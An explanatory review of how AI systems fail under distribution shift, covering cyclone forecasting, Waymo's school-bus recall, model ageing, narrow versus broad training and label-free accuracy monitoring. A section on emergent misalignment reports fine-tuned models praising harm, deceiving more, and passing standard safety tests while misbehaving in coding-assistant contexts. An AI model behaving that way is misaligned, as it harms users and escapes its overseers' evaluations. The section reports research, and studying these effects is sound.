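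Newer models do better on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three ensemble models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on the IFS ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, which has run live since June 2025, was trained on a dedicated cyclone database and general weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it forecasts storm strength better than specialised models. Poor forecasts of cyclone strength therefore seem to be at least partly a problem of training data. Neither result shows how the models perform on storms stronger than any in their training data.

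### A forecast model that never saw a strong cyclone

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created that situation deliberately in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained FourCastNet, a learned model that forecasts in six-hour steps and feeds each result into the next, on five versions of the weather data for 1979–2015. For each version they trained five copies from different random starting points, making 25 models.

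The study measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. It counted storms as Category 5, the strongest class, if their central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), and the test used 20 such storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of the 20 strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
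| A random quarter removed, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| The quarter with tropical pressures below 988 hPa removed (roughly Categories 3 to 5) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed only from the Western Pacific, or only from the North Atlantic | Storms in that ocean strengthened, often to below 970 hPa, but usually less accurately than with all the data |

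The second row rules out a smaller training set as the cause. The models in the third row had seen Category 1 and 2 storms but could not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in training, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 of their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa, while almost all forecasts from the models in the first two rows fell below 970 hPa. A forecaster relying on the third-row models would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

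The weakness did not show up in the usual scores. Models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strongest storms about as well as models trained on the full data. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The partial success in the last row of the table suggests that a model can learn about strong storms in one ocean from those in another. In 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, the models trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as those trained on everything. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. Many have equally low pressure, but they draw energy from contrasts between warm and cold air instead of from condensing moisture, and their winds follow a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that another learned model, GraphCast,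 predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar rain had fallen in other regions.

Good forecasts did not require the models to obey the physics of a cyclone. Away from the ground, the winds of a real one approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

where $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed, $g$ gravity and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the model had seen strong storms. A broken balance therefore does not explain the difference between them, and enforcing it might not cure the failure.

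Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, which takes little enough compute to retrain 25 times. They expect the result to hold for other models that learn in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues' soft ceiling is consistent with this. But nobody has repeated the experiment on the current operational models.

### Driverless cars and school buses

Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and the human drivers covered about 222 billion miles. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the company's crash rate per mile was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

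Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the government, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the figures comparable, the researchers removed duplicates and minor incidents, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes they reviewed from all companies, so the result depends on their judgement. With 64 crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the figures do not compare Waymo with a sober, attentive driver.

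Waymo's own figures cover more driving, over 220 million miles. According to the trade newsletter EVwire, the company claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over that distance, or 45 fewer crashes. That implies about 3 such crashes where 48 would be expected, so the percentage is based on very few events.

None of these rates would reveal a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, explains why some of its cars did not stay stopped. The software had long included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts what other road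 users will do. After that, a car could stop for a school bus and then drive on because the software had wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigating a rise in such cases find the cause |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
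| 2 December | Waymo decides to issue a recall |

Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault. The IIHS crash data end in 2024, so however accurate they are, they could not have shown a fault introduced by a 2025 update.

Cameras on the buses also recorded the cars. In December 2025 Good Morning America reported that Austin's school district had counted at least 19 cases since August. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

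On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a different failure. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and drove on after the worker answered "No". Five human drivers also passed the bus, so software is not alone in breaking this rule. But a single software release can put the same fault into thousands of cars at once, and testing the software alone would not have caught the worker's mistake.

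### Error and the age of a model

A new version of the software caused the cars' fault. A model that nobody changes can also get worse as conditions diverge from those in its training data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured this on 32 datasets: next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the next-day prices of 11 shares. They tested four kinds of model on each dataset, from penalised linear regression to a neural network, for a total of 128 combinations of model and dataset.

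For each combination they ran 20,000 simulated launches. They picked a random date $t_0$, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from $\Delta$ days later. They then computed the relative error

$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

where MSE is the average squared error, so a value of 2 means that this error has doubled. They kept only combinations in which the new model explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If the variation itself stays the same, doubling the error lowers 90% to 80%, but it lowers 70% to 40%.

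Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, and others performed well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low while the spread between good and bad results widened. The pattern depended on the model as well as the data. On one dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year while the linear model stayed accurate.

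They conclude that data drift alone cannot explain the ageing. That is true of drift a user would notice in a graph, since they excluded datasets with abrupt changes. But a model that nobody updates always gives the same answer to the same input, so its average error can rise lastingly only if the inputs or their correct answers have changed. Models differ in how much a given change raises their error. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price above the highest in that data. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling in weather models.

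The 91% figure does not apply to AI systems in general. Of the 32 datasets, 26 come from airports or shares, and these are not independent, because neighbouring airports have the same storms and shares are affected by the same market swings. The figure also counts every combination that got worse, whether or not the loss would matter to a user.

Other evidence on ageing is mixed. *Wild-Time* found an average performance drop of 20%, but on datasets chosen because they show such drops. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes a sepsis model, built on the kind of inputs that Epic's model used, whose AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, though only some of the models it tested got worse. In October 2025, ECMWF's technical advisers noted that AIFS and several other learned weather models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. They did not say how much of the loss was due to ageing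 rather than a year of harder weather.

### How soon errors come to light

| System | When the truth is known | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | As soon as the forecast date arrives | Failure on events that have not yet happened |
| Driverless car | At once for a crash | Dangerous acts that cause no crash, unless someone records them |
| Ageing prediction model | From hours to years, depending on the outcome | Any decline since the last known outcomes |

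ECMWF can compare a five-day forecast with thousands of station readings five days later, so an error in everyday temperatures shows up within weeks. Fast feedback did not help with the strongest storms in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because the failure did not show up in everyday weather. Their six-year test period had 20 such storms, or three to four a year, so a weather service using such a model could wait months before the failure showed up.

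Waymo found the first school-bus case about a week after it installed the release widely, and finished the repair eight weeks later. It could do this because it monitors its cars and because buses in Austin carry cameras. In a city without bus cameras, the police would probably have issued fewer citations. Detecting a change in the crash rate takes far more driving, and the rarer the crash, the more miles are needed.

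Vela and colleagues' models predict outcomes known within about a day, so their owners could spot an abrupt failure quickly and retrain. A lender has to wait much longer to see who defaults. If that takes a year and the lender approves 100 loans a day, it will have approved 36,500 loans before it has full results for the first day's borrowers.

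## Does narrow training make assurance easier or brittleness worse?

Nearly all the systems described so far are narrow, meaning that they do one job, such as finding tumours, forecasting the weather or driving a car. Some argue that narrowness makes a system easier to test and trust, and others that narrow training makes it fail as soon as conditions change. The two sides often mean different things by "narrow", which can describe the task, the training data or the conditions of use.

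### Three things called narrow

A task is narrow if the system takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer. Training data are narrow if they come from few sources, such as one hospital or one camera. Conditions of use are narrow if the system receives only a few kinds of input and these change little over time.

The three can vary separately. In the table, the task is always to mark tumour tissue on slides.

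| | Narrow use | Varied use |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow training** | A detector trained on one laboratory's slides and used only there | The same detector sold to hospitals with other stains and scanners |
| **Broad training** | A detector trained on slides from 50 laboratories and used in one of them | That detector sold to hospitals that supplied no slides |

If a detector is used only in the laboratory that supplied its training data, its held-out score is a fair forecast of its performance. If it is sold to other laboratories, it may do much worse, as the Camelyon17 network did at a new hospital. With data from 50 laboratories, developers can score the detector on each one separately, or leave some out of training to test how well it works in an unfamiliar laboratory.

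A system can also move from one cell to another while the model stays the same. If the laboratory buys a new scanner, the conditions of use are no longer those the developers sampled.

### Why narrowness might help

When a task is narrow and the conditions are few, developers can list the conditions and sample each of them. Suppose a laboratory has four scanners, three stains and five types of tissue. That makes 60 combinations, and 200 labelled slides for each comes to 12,000. If ten more yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether the tissue has a fold in it, there are 61,440 combinations, and 200 slides for each comes to about 12.3 million.

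Developers can also state what a narrow system should do. A pathologist can check whether a program flagged every tumour more than two millimetres across, but nobody can write down the right response to every request a chatbot might receive. Failures are also easier to trace. Waymo's engineers, for example, found that one software change had caused the school-bus fault.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes a related argument about much more powerful systems. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that each perform a bounded task, rather than one general agent. Abilities that a task does not need use up computing resources, so he argues that a system optimised for both the task and efficiency will lose them. An efficient translation program, for example, will never plan a vehicle's route. The scope of a system's abilities can therefore be "fuzzy, yet bounded"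 even if nobody understands how it works inside. Developers can also test each component separately and reuse the ones that work.

Drexler does not ask for narrow training data. His main example is machine translation, a bounded task for which developers train programs on huge collections of general text. He expects translation to improve as the programs learn more about sport, history and chemistry.

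Drexler's argument is about which tasks a system cannot perform, so it does not settle how accurately the system performs its own task on unfamiliar inputs. A translation program that cannot plan a route can still mistranslate a dialect. Drexler also notes that nobody gives translation programs a formal definition of translation, because the training data and objective define the task implicitly. That is convenient for developers, but a definition made of examples gives little guidance on inputs unlike any of them, which weakens the claim that the required behaviour of a narrow system is easy to state.

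Narrow training worked well for triage at one hospital. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a small language model, MacBERT, trained on the hospital's own data to sort patients' online requests. It outperformed a Chinese medical model and a general language model with 70 times as many parameters, neither of which had trained on that hospital's requests. The paper calls the comparison asymmetric and attributes MacBERT's advantage to the hospital's administrative rules, which it had to learn. The same training could be a handicap at a hospital with different rules, but the comparison did not include such a hospital.

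### Why narrowness might hurt

Less varied training data leaves more room for underspecification. If one laboratory's stain turns tumour cells dark purple, for example, colour may predict tumours there as accurately as cell crowding does. Adding slides from laboratories with paler stains would make the colour rule fail in training. A held-out test from the first laboratory would not reveal that a model relied on colour, just as ordinary scores did not reveal the weakness of the weather models trained without strong cyclones.

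More varied training data helps only if it breaks the link between a misleading cue and the label. Pooling X-rays from two hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates created a link between hospital system and diagnosis.

### CLIP and the variety of its training images

CLIP, with its captioned web images, gives the best-known evidence for broad training. Models trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and CLIP models lose about 6. Models with higher test scores tend to do better after a shift anyway, so researchers compare CLIP with the line through the ImageNet-trained models. If $\beta$ is the function that gives this line, a model's effective robustness is

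$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

For example, the line Recht and colleagues fitted predicts about 63% on the rebuilt set for a model that scores 75% on the original. A model that scores 75% on the original and 69% on the rebuilt set therefore has an effective robustness of about 6 points.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness advantage over ordinary ImageNet models.

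- **Amount of data.** Earlier studies had trained models on random fractions of a dataset. Accuracy changed, but the models stayed on the same line.
- **Captions.** The researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained the same type of network on these images, once with the captions and once with ordinary class labels. The caption-trained models roughly followed the usual ImageNet line.
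- **The training objective**, which rewards a network for matching each image to its own caption, contributed little or nothing.
- **Text prompts at test time**, which let CLIP classify images from class names, also contributed little or nothing.
- **Source of the images.** Large gains appeared only when this changed.

The researchers also trained a network on about 15 million web images without a language model. They took class labels from simple word matches in the captions, and the network was about as accurate as one trained CLIP-style on the same images. They argue that captions help indirectly, by letting developers use varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

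Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but a web collection is also likely to contain sketches, paintings and cluttered rooms like those in the shifted test sets. Some of the gain may therefore come from training data that cover the new conditions, rather than from a general ability to handle new ones. This distinction matters less to a buyer, who mainly wants the conditions of use covered, but it suggests that broad data will help less with conditions that web photographs rarely show. For example, the CLIP model fine-tuned on iWildCam still did much worse on new cameras than on familiar ones.

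### What fine-tuning can cost

Developers often build a narrow system by fine-tuning a broadly trained model on data for one task. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can remove some of the benefit of broad training.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the network's weights. Linear probing keeps the network fixed and trains only a new last layer. The paper tested both on ten dataset shifts, including one from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe.

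| Method | Familiar setting, average accuracy | After the shift, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing in five of the six familiar settings but worse on eight of the ten shifts. A developer who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would usually have chosen the one that did worse under shift.

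This can happen in a tiny model that predicts $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are features from pretraining and $v$ is the new last layer. The right answer is $2x_1+2x_2$, and pretraining has correctly given both inputs equal weight, so $b_1=b_2=1$. In the data for the new task, $x_2$ is always 0.

1. Linear probing leaves the features alone and finds $v=2$. The model is then right for every input.
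2. Full fine-tuning starts with $v=0$ and adjusts $v$ and $b_1$ together until $v\,b_1=2$, which happens at about $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$. The training data contain no information about $b_2$, so it stays at 1.
3. Both models are perfect on the familiar data. For a new case with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the right answer is 2, and the fine-tuned model gives 1.25.

Training the last layer first avoids the problem. Fine-tuning then starts from $v=2$, where the error is already zero, and leaves the features unchanged. On the real benchmarks, this two-step method took about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and matched or beat it on all ten shifts.

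The size of the loss depends on the choice of benchmarks. On one benchmark, where networks train on sketches and then classify photographs, clip art and paintings, full fine-tuning scored 24 points lower than linear probing. Excluding that benchmark lowers the average loss from 7 points to 5 over the remaining nine shifts. The loss also requires good pretrained features and a large shift. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, which is very close to the original, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning also did better under a larger shift, scoring 71% against 66% for linear probing. Heavy specialisation therefore suits a system whose conditions of use will stay close to its training data and is risky otherwise.

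### Specialised and general clinical tools

Doctors now choose between general language models and products built for medicine. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, compared the two. The revised version, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, tested two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

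*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a comparison of general AI models with clinical products. Three AI models judged answers to 500 questions from two public benchmarks. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on these questions and their answers, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each response without knowing which system had produced it. The general models outperformed the clinical products on all three sets of questions.

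In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer of the first version accepted that general models may well score higher on standard benchmarks but thought the study's design could not support the paper's conclusions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stand by their results and disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models, but the company had helped design and run the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers. The doctors' questions are the strongest part of the published study, although Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that ratings of whole answers favour models that write fluently.

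Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence about shift. The study did not test any system in both a familiar setting and a new one. The products also differ in their underlying models, their sources and how they present answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the breadth of the training data. They are not very narrow either, because they answer questions about all of medicine.

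Other comparisons have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but notes that the models differ in scale and generation as well as in specialisation. In *PsychiatryBench*, Google's open medical model MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, a bounded task, but scored about 82% on writing management plans and 88% on linked series of questions, where the best general models reached about 96%.

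Comparisons between more similar models favour specialisation. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models trained on clinical notes beat general models that had used a similar amount of computation. A model trained on published medical research did not beat much smaller clinical models, even though it had used the most computation. Both kinds of text are medical, but only the notes resembled the tasks. The models were small by today's standards, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

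*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares MedGemma with Gemma 3, the general model of the same size. MedGemma did only slightly worse on general benchmarks. This is useful to a hospital that needs both medical and general abilities, but it counts against Drexler's expectation that abilities outside the task will disappear. Fine-tuning a general model is often cheaper than building a small one from scratch, and it preserves most of the general abilities.

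### When narrow fine-tuning changes everything else

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for harming or controlling people, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

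The model's task and fine-tuning data were both narrow, but its behaviour changed on topics that neither covered. A held-out test made of more coding examples would not have revealed this change, because it would have measured only how closely the model imitated the insecure code in its fine-tuning data.

Later studies support the finding but limit it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, and scores worsened on the five other benchmarks. Of 12 open models, however, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each the largest in its family, became significantly misaligned with both random seeds. The models that began with better alignment scores deteriorated more, perhaps partly because a model that starts with a poor score has less room to fall.

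The effect is not specific to code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models, each fine-tuned on misaligned examples from one field, using 168 prompts from outside that field and eight answers per prompt.

| Field of the fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers out of 1,344 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sport | 367 | 27.3% |

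These rates are not directly comparable with the original 20%, because the questions differ. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the harm varies across questions, and that the original model's internal activity on a question helped to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Testers might therefore be able to guess which questions to test, but they would have to test well beyond the fine-tuning task.

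*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that ordinary safety tests can miss the problem. The researchers fine-tuned several models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The DeepSeek model seemed aligned on a standard evaluation that used general questions, whatever the proportion of insecure code. But when the instructions at the start of a conversation described a coding assistant, the context most like its training, the model gave misaligned answers, and they became more common as that proportion rose.

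All these experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they do not show that a hospital would corrupt a model by fine-tuning it on correct records. The effect may also be easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse it. Inconsistent answers are a milder problem that may be more common. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) posed 20 short factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threat. The leading general models answered consistently, while the narrowly fine-tuned ones did poorly. The two groups were different models, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the gap.

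A large language model fine-tuned to sort pathology reports may well be able to give advice on finance, which a small network trained from scratch to sort slides cannot do. The language model's owner therefore has to restrict its inputs and outputs, or test its behaviour outside the task as well.

### When each side is right

Narrow training makes assurance easier when the conditions of use are also narrow and someone checks that they stay that way, as with the hospital triage program and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. In such cases, a general model may cost more and add untested abilities without improving the result.

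Narrow training makes brittleness worse when the system will be used in conditions missing from its training data. Broader data help if they cover those conditions and the source of a case does not predict its label. This applies to most products sold to many hospitals, even if their task is narrow.

Existing studies do not yet show whether broad training also makes the held-out score a better forecast of performance in deployment, which matters as much for assurance as accuracy does. Fang and colleagues measured how far accuracy under shift exceeded the level predicted from held-out accuracy, and the clinical comparisons ranked products. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara came closer to testing the question when they trained mortality models on single hospitals and on regions, but the regional models had three times as much data, so the effect of breadth cannot be separated from the effect of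 quantity.

A decisive experiment would change only the number of sources of training data and keep the task, the network, the share of positive cases and the number of training examples the same. With 30 hospitals, for example, researchers could train one set of models on 10,000 cases from a single hospital and another on 1,000 cases from each of ten hospitals.

1. Repeat the single-hospital training at each of the ten hospitals, and train every model from several seeds, because a pretrained network can vary a great deal from seed to seed.
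2. Score every model on held-out cases from its own sources and on cases from the 20 hospitals that supplied no training data.
3. Train a local model at each of those 20 hospitals, to separate harder patients from a real shortfall.
4. Run the whole experiment once with networks trained from scratch and once with a broadly pretrained one, because broad pretraining might make up for narrow fine-tuning data.

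The main result would be the difference between each model's held-out score and its score at each new hospital. If this difference were smaller and more consistent for the ten-source models, broad training would make assurance easier as well as improving accuracy. If they were more accurate on average but just as unpredictable at any one hospital, each buyer would still need a local test.

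## Estimating and monitoring accuracy in the field

Testing a model locally requires labels, but in daily use labels often arrive late or never. Without them, the model's owner has only its inputs and predictions. Several methods estimate accuracy from these, and each relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually attaches a probability to each answer. If these probabilities were well calibrated, their average would equal the model's accuracy, but modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the average is too high. Garg et al. (2022) propose a correction called average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

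1. Measure the model's accuracy on the held-out test.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves the same share of held-out cases above it.
3. Estimate field accuracy as the share of unlabelled field cases above that threshold.

Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 held-out cases right. A threshold of 0.78 leaves eight of them above it.

| | Confidence in each answer | Average | Above 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
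| Held-out cases | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 | 87.5% | 8 of 10 |
| Field cases | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.88, 0.83, 0.80, 0.75, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 | 80.9% | 6 of 10 |

The method estimates a field accuracy of 60%, whereas averaging the confidence scores would give 81%. The threshold does not identify which answers are right. It only has to make the number of confident answers equal the number of right ones, so one of the eight confident answers may be wrong and one of the two doubtful ones right.

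Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy in the field as the share of unlabeled examples on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, chosen so that this share matches accuracy on held-out data. The method assumes that the same threshold also gives the right share in the field, which fails when a model becomes confidently wrong. After a sudden change in a bank's loan policy, for example, the model's confidence and the estimate stay the same while accuracy falls. Garg and colleagues found errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods, but they also proved that no estimator works for every kind of shift, for much the same reason that no training method does.

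### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A line fitted to many models' scores before and after a shift can convert a held-out score into a field score, but fitting it normally requires field labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate the line for neural networks without those labels. They measured agreement, the share of cases on which two networks give the same answer, before and after the shift, and it followed almost the same line as accuracy.

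1. Take several networks trained on the same data.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on the held-out cases and on unlabelled field cases.
3. Fit a line through the pairs, using the probit scale.
4. Put a network's held-out accuracy into the equation of that line.

On FMoW, the satellite images from later years, the agreement line was

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{field})=0.954\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out})-0.121$$

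The original WILDS network scored 59.7% on held-out images, and this line predicts that it would score 54.5% on later images. Its measured accuracy on those images was 53.0%. The estimate is close, but it is an average, so it does not show the much larger drop in Africa.

The method assumes that the two lines coincide, which Baek and colleagues observed on many benchmarks but did not derive from theory. Users can partly check the method without labels by seeing whether the agreement points lie on a line. They did on six of the eight shifts in the main comparison, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97, and where the line held, the average error of the estimates was at most two percentage points. On Camelyon17 the $R^2$ was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, so a hospital could have seen from agreement alone that the method was unreliable for its slides.

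The check would miss errors in networks that all rely on the same shortcut, since they could all be wrong and still agree. The agreement and accuracy lines match only for neural networks, not for random forests and other older methods. A hospital that buys one finished product usually has no other networks to compare it with.

### How large the errors are

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues compared confidence-based estimators on artificially corrupted CIFAR images and on photographs of skin lesions. They trained the skin model on one collection and tested it on seven others from different institutions. The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

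| Estimator | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Skin lesions, seven other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Combination of several estimators | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Thresholding removes most of the error, but on the real clinical shift an estimate of 85% would still typically be about eight points too high or too low. The combination did better, with an error of 3.9 points, but Li and colleagues used different combinations for different tasks, so the error may be larger on a new task. They did not test agreement between models.

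Other measures were much harder to estimate. The combination's error, averaged over the three tasks, was 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. A clinic that cares about missed melanomas or needless biopsies therefore gets much less help than one that cares about overall accuracy. Li and colleagues designed the tool for changes of scanner or site, and warn that its settings may not carry over when the patients differ or the link between confidence and correctness changes. They recommend labelling a small local sample in severe cases.

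Part of the weakness may come from judging a model by its own outputs, which become more biased after a shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines them with the answers of an outside foundation model and reports consistent improvements. Choosing among models is easier than estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without labels. In the best case, its ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true one, which for six models means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. A hospital could use such a ranking to pick a model, but not to decide whether the best of the six is good enough.

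### Prediction sets and their coverage

Conformal prediction returns a list of labels instead of a single answer and is designed to achieve a chosen coverage, the share of cases whose list contains the right label. One common version is adaptive prediction sets, which can be set to a coverage of 90%, for example.

1. Set aside 1,000 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each one, rank the labels by the model's probability and add up the probabilities from the top down to the right label. The total is the case's score.
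3. Take the 901st smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new case, list every label whose running total is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.92 and the model gives a patient a 0.70 probability of influenza, 0.18 of a cold, 0.09 of COVID-19 and 0.03 of hay fever. The running totals are 0.70, 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00, so the list contains influenza and a cold.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be longer. But the guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the 1,000 calibration cases (every order of the combined cases must be equally likely), and dataset shift violates this condition.

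Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured such failures on supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. The eight tasks were to fill in fields of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July and tested them on later records, repeating each task with 50 random seeds.

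| Field to predict | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The other three tasks lost between 8.5 and 11.3 points. When Lee repeated the exercise using only pre-pandemic records, the losses were at least six times smaller.

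The models in the worst tasks depended heavily on a single input. For shipping conditions and sales group, that input was the sales document number, and only about 2% of the numbers in the training and test records appeared in both. The models did not become less confident on unfamiliar numbers. Their lists got shorter as coverage collapsed, so their answers would have looked more precise to a user. An estimator based on confidence would probably have missed the failure too.

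Adjusting the threshold as true labels arrive can restore coverage, but it makes the predictions less useful. This method raised coverage for the sales group by about 72 percentage points, while its lists grew to contain 74% to 89% of the 459 possible groups.

### Answering only some cases

Another safeguard is to let a model answer only when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to a person. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how to certify such a system, for example to show that at least 90% of its answers are right. The certifier counts the errors $E$ among $n$ labelled cases that the model answered. The certificate is granted only if so few errors would be unlikely from a system that is wrong 10% of the time:

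$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(n,\,0.10)\le E]\le 0.05$$

With 179 answered cases, at most 11 may be wrong. The result applies to the distribution that supplied those cases.

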